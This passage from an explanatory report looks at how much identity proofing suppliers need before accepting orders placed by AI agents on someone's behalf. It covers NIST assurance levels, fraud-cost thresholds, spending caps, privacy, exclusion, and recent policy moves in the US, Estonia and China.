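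In the fourth step, the organisation considers how the identity check itself could harm privacy or create barriers for honest users, and which methods attackers currently use. It may then replace a required check with a compensating control. For example, a payment service whose users lack good documents could accept weaker evidence and review transactions more strictly. NIST requires the organisation to record the reason and any remaining risk.

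Each group's rating depends on what its members can do. In NIST's example, a water treatment plant would rate technicians, auditors and system administrators separately. In a delegation chain, the rating can likewise depend on the scope. Q's delegation exposes the supplier to a loss of €500, although the director authorised €10,000. But the supplier may hold ten such chains from the same director, so it should base the rating on the total of all open orders that depend on her.

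### Three delegations compared

Applied to three delegations, the method might give these results:

| Delegation | Main harm from an impostor | Rating | Starting level | Possible adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 purchase | The supplier loses €50 | Insignificant or low | None or IAL1 | Payment in advance |
| €50,000 order on invoice | The supplier loses the goods | Moderate, or high for a small supplier | IAL2 or IAL3 | A call to the firm, part payment, delivery in stages |
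| Access to medical records | A stranger reads or changes them | Moderate or high | IAL2 or IAL3 | Notice to the patient, read-only access, a limit on the number of records |

For the €50 purchase, the supplier doesn't need to verify the buyer's identity if the card network guarantees payment. NIST accepts that lower levels may suit guest payments, where the buyer has no lasting account. If the supplier sends an invoice instead, the two parts of NIST's guidance conflict. The harm is still low, which leads to IAL1, but the buyer can commit fraud directly, which fits the description of IAL2. The supplier can more easily ask for the €50 in advance than resolve this conflict.

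The assurance level for the €50,000 order depends partly on the supplier. The loss might be serious for a large distributor, while a workshop with a few employees might have to close. In either case, the supplier has to confirm that the director may spend this much, which it can do by calling the firm for a few minutes.

A supplier can recover lost money from an insurer, but a hospital that releases medical records to the wrong person can't undo the disclosure. Reviewing releases afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for a good identity check. The hospital could instead notify the patient at an address it already has and wait a day before releasing anything that isn't urgent.

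The rating also depends on what the agent may do with the records. Permission to read one patient's vaccination dates might justify a moderate rating. If the agent can delete an allergy from her file, an impostor could injure her, so the rating should be high. An agent that can search thousands of patients' files needs IAL3, going by NIST's description of that level. The hospital is this agent's root issuer, so it has to identify the employee who authorised the agent and confirm that this employee may grant such access.

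### When fraud pays

NIST's ratings measure harm to victims, but a fraudster cares about his own profit. Suppose each attempt to pass an identity check costs him c and succeeds with probability q. If a false identity gives him authority worth V, his expected profit per attempt is

```
profit = q · V − c
```

Fraud therefore pays when

```
V > c / q
```

The figures below are invented, and the three checks don't correspond to NIST's levels.

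| Check | Cost of an attempt (c) | Chance of success (q) | Fraud pays above (c/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | €20 | 0.2 | €100 |
| Thorough | €500 | 0.02 | €25,000 |
| In person | €5,000 | 0.001 | €5,000,000 |

The last column also shows the fraudster's average cost per success. He needs about 50 attempts at €500 each to pass the thorough check once.

On these figures, the quick check is enough for a single €50 purchase, but Q's €480 order needs the thorough check and a €50,000 order needs the in-person check. NIST's method might have let a large distributor stop at IAL2, because the distributor can survive the loss. But the fraudster still profits and has reason to try again, so a supplier should consider the fraudster's gain as well as its own loss.

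### Reused identities and spending caps

These thresholds assume that the fraudster uses each false identity once. If he can use it n times before anyone notices, and gains V each time, fraud pays when

```
V > c / (q · n)
```

| Check | Used once | Used 20 times | Used 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | €100 | €5 | €0.10 |
| Thorough | €25,000 | €1,250 | €25 |
| In person | €5,000,000 | €250,000 | €5,000 |

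Agents make reuse easier because software can place a thousand orders in the time a person needs to place one. With the thorough check, a series of €480 orders becomes profitable at the 53rd order.

A spending cap solves this by limiting the total. If the supplier allows at most €20,000 of unpaid orders from one root issuer, the fraudster can't gain more than that, however many orders he places. This is below €25,000, so the thorough check is enough again.

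The cap has to apply to the verified person or firm, since the fraudster could otherwise start again with a new key. If 50 suppliers each allow €20,000, the fraudster could get €1 million with one false identity, so the suppliers would need a shared tally or separate caps below €500 each.

The formula doesn't account for the fraudster reselling a stolen drill for half its price, which would double the threshold, or learning from each failure, which would lower it. The formula also applies poorly to a jealous relative who wants to read someone's medical records, because he isn't trying to make a profit.

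The fraudster will also look for a cheaper method. Suppose he pays a willing accomplice €2,000 to go through the check in person under her own name. She passes almost every time, because she is who she claims to be. The threshold then drops from €5 million to about €2,000. Checking her entitlement stops her from making commitments for somebody else's firm, but she can still register her own firm and leave its bills unpaid. A cap on new customers would limit that loss, but a better identity check wouldn't.

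### Privacy

Every identity check creates a record that somebody can steal, and NIST counts a breach of proofing records among the risks of an identity system. In its *Comment to FinCEN on AML/CFT Programs*, Coin Center, a US cryptocurrency advocacy group, also argues that collecting too much information creates serious risks. It adds that sophisticated criminals can easily forge the photos of driving licences that financial firms ask customers to send. This is a good argument against emailed photos, but it doesn't apply to the signed data in a passport chip.

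Selective disclosure reduces what the supplier sees. In a common design, the identity provider combines each claim about the director with a random number, hashes the result, and signs the list of hashes. The director reveals only the claims she chooses, with their random numbers, and the supplier checks them against the signed hashes. The supplier might learn her name and the level of her identity check, but not her date of birth or passport number. The identity provider still knows all the claims. Two suppliers can also recognise the same signed list, unless she uses a newly issued one for each.

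With a pseudonym backed by a verified issuer, the supplier doesn't need her name either. The issuer checks her identity once and gives her a different identifier for each supplier, for instance

```
pseudonym = HMAC(issuer's secret, person, supplier)
```

Each supplier always gets the same identifier for a customer, so it can cap her spending, but different suppliers get different identifiers and can't match their records. If she commits fraud, the issuer can disclose her name under rules agreed in advance. A cap across all suppliers is harder because someone has to add up her spending, and if the issuer does this, it learns where she shops.

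Pseudonyms suit a private buyer placing a €480 order better than a firm placing a €50,000 one. The supplier needs the firm's name for the invoice, so only the director's personal details are worth hiding.

### Exclusion and cost

Strict proofing also shuts out honest people who have no passport, no recent phone or no reliable internet connection. NIST requires organisations to look for such barriers and suggests appointments at a post office, a community centre or the applicant's home. An organisation can also let people who have passed only a weaker check use the less sensitive parts of its service. For example, a supplier could take prepaid orders from anyone and require proofing only for credit.

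The price of a check matters most for small purchases. If a check costs the supplier €40 (another invented figure), it adds 80% to the cost of a €50 purchase but less than 0.1% to the cost of a €50,000 one. Reusing one check at many suppliers spreads the cost, but it also makes a false identity that passes the check more valuable.

A deposit can replace part of the check. Suppose the buyer leaves a deposit D and loses it with probability p after a successful fraud. Fraud then pays when

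```
V > c / q + p · D
```

Adding a €1,000 deposit to the quick check, with an even chance of losing the deposit, raises the threshold from €100 to €600. This covers one €480 order but not two. A deposit requires no passport, so it helps people without documents, but it excludes people without €1,000.

If the identity provider is liable for false identities and has to compensate suppliers, it has a reason to improve its checks, which it knows more about than any supplier does. But it may also turn away applicants with unusual documents, who would then be excluded again.

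### Concentrated power

If every supplier demands a credential from one of a few providers, those providers can decide who gets to use agents for business. A provider that withdrew the director's credential by mistake would stop all her agents at every supplier at once, and a government could deliberately do the same to a critic.

Accepting many providers spreads this power, but a fraudster will then apply to the one with the lowest c/q. The supplier can reduce this problem by setting a separate cap for each provider based on the quality of its checks. Providers should also have to offer an appeal when they withdraw a credential and, unless they suspect fraud, give notice first.

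Together, these objections are a good case against requiring proof of identity from everyone who sends an agent to buy something. They are much weaker for the root issuer of a €50,000 order or a request for medical records, because the harm is greater and the extra cost of checking identity is comparatively small. For small purchases, prepayment and caps protect the supplier without identity checks.

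### Government action by October 2026

No government described here has set an assurance level for a delegation to an agent. In February 2026, NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues for a project on agent identity. They ask how to handle agents that act on somebody's behalf and how to link an agent's identity to a human's, but don't propose answers.

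The project would start with agents inside organisations, where the organisation has more control. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial effort, although public-facing agents could come later. To the supplier, Q is such an external agent, so even a successful first project may not help the supplier much. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk that one of the paper's authors will give on 10 November, says the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. It still describes the demonstration project as planned.

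US financial regulators have settled a narrower point, that a bank may use a state's mobile driving licence or another government-issued digital credential to check a new customer's identity. FinCEN (the Treasury's financial crime unit) and the staff of four other agencies said so in September 2026, in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Treatment of Verifiable Digital Credentials*. The credential must be unexpired, show nationality or residence, and include a photograph or similar safeguard. The bank doesn't have to accept such credentials, and it must take any signs of fraud into account.

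A bank may also use a credential from a private issuer, but it must then ensure that the issuer authenticates people as strictly as the bank would. Government credentials have an advantage because a bank can generally rely on them as it does on other government identification. This advantage adds to the worry about concentrated power.

FinCEN states that the answers create no new legal requirements. They concern human customers and do not cover agents. They matter to the supplier only indirectly, because a bank that has checked the director this way could later vouch for her identity.

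Estonia announced the most ambitious plan, though it later changed its description of it. *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (ERR News, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved an "AI personal identification code" in June. Under the plan, a person or firm could restrict an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment, or acting within a financial limit. These restrictions are similar to a scope in a delegation chain.

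In his August essay *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) wrote that Estonia wanted to extend its existing system of identity and delegated authority to agents without granting them new rights or legal personhood. He was giving his personal view, not the government's, and rejected some news reports' description of the plan as giving legal rights to software.

Anni Lehari, who leads the government's project, has since said that agents will not receive personal identification codes and called the announcement a communications tactic, according to ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*. She considers it essential that others can link an agent to the person it acts for, whatever the technical solution, and that this person remains responsible. Meelis Kull, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Tartu, thought codes were sensible because they could help show whom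 an agent acts for. He added that identity doesn't prevent mistakes, so people must be able to revoke an agent's authority.

Lehari's approach is consistent with the argument from attenuation, since it checks the person's identity and requires only that the agent be linked to that person. But it is far from finished. Estonia has about 800 direct public services, and Lehari says the state has no secure way yet to let AI operate in them. Her project, Aruait, has €1 million and runs until the end of 2028.

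China has gone furthest in giving agents their own identities. In June 2026 its market regulator released a national standard for connecting agents, which aims to cut costs and improve security (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). The standard's seven parts include identity codes, identity management and tool use. At a meeting in Beijing, organisers issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries (Lin and Zhang, 2026, *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*).

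A unique code can help investigators trace an agent after a fraud, but a supplier can't use it to check how much of a firm's money the agent may spend. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for standards on agent identifiers. As Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* points out, the plan doesn't yet specify how agents will authenticate themselves or how anyone will establish their authority to act for a user.
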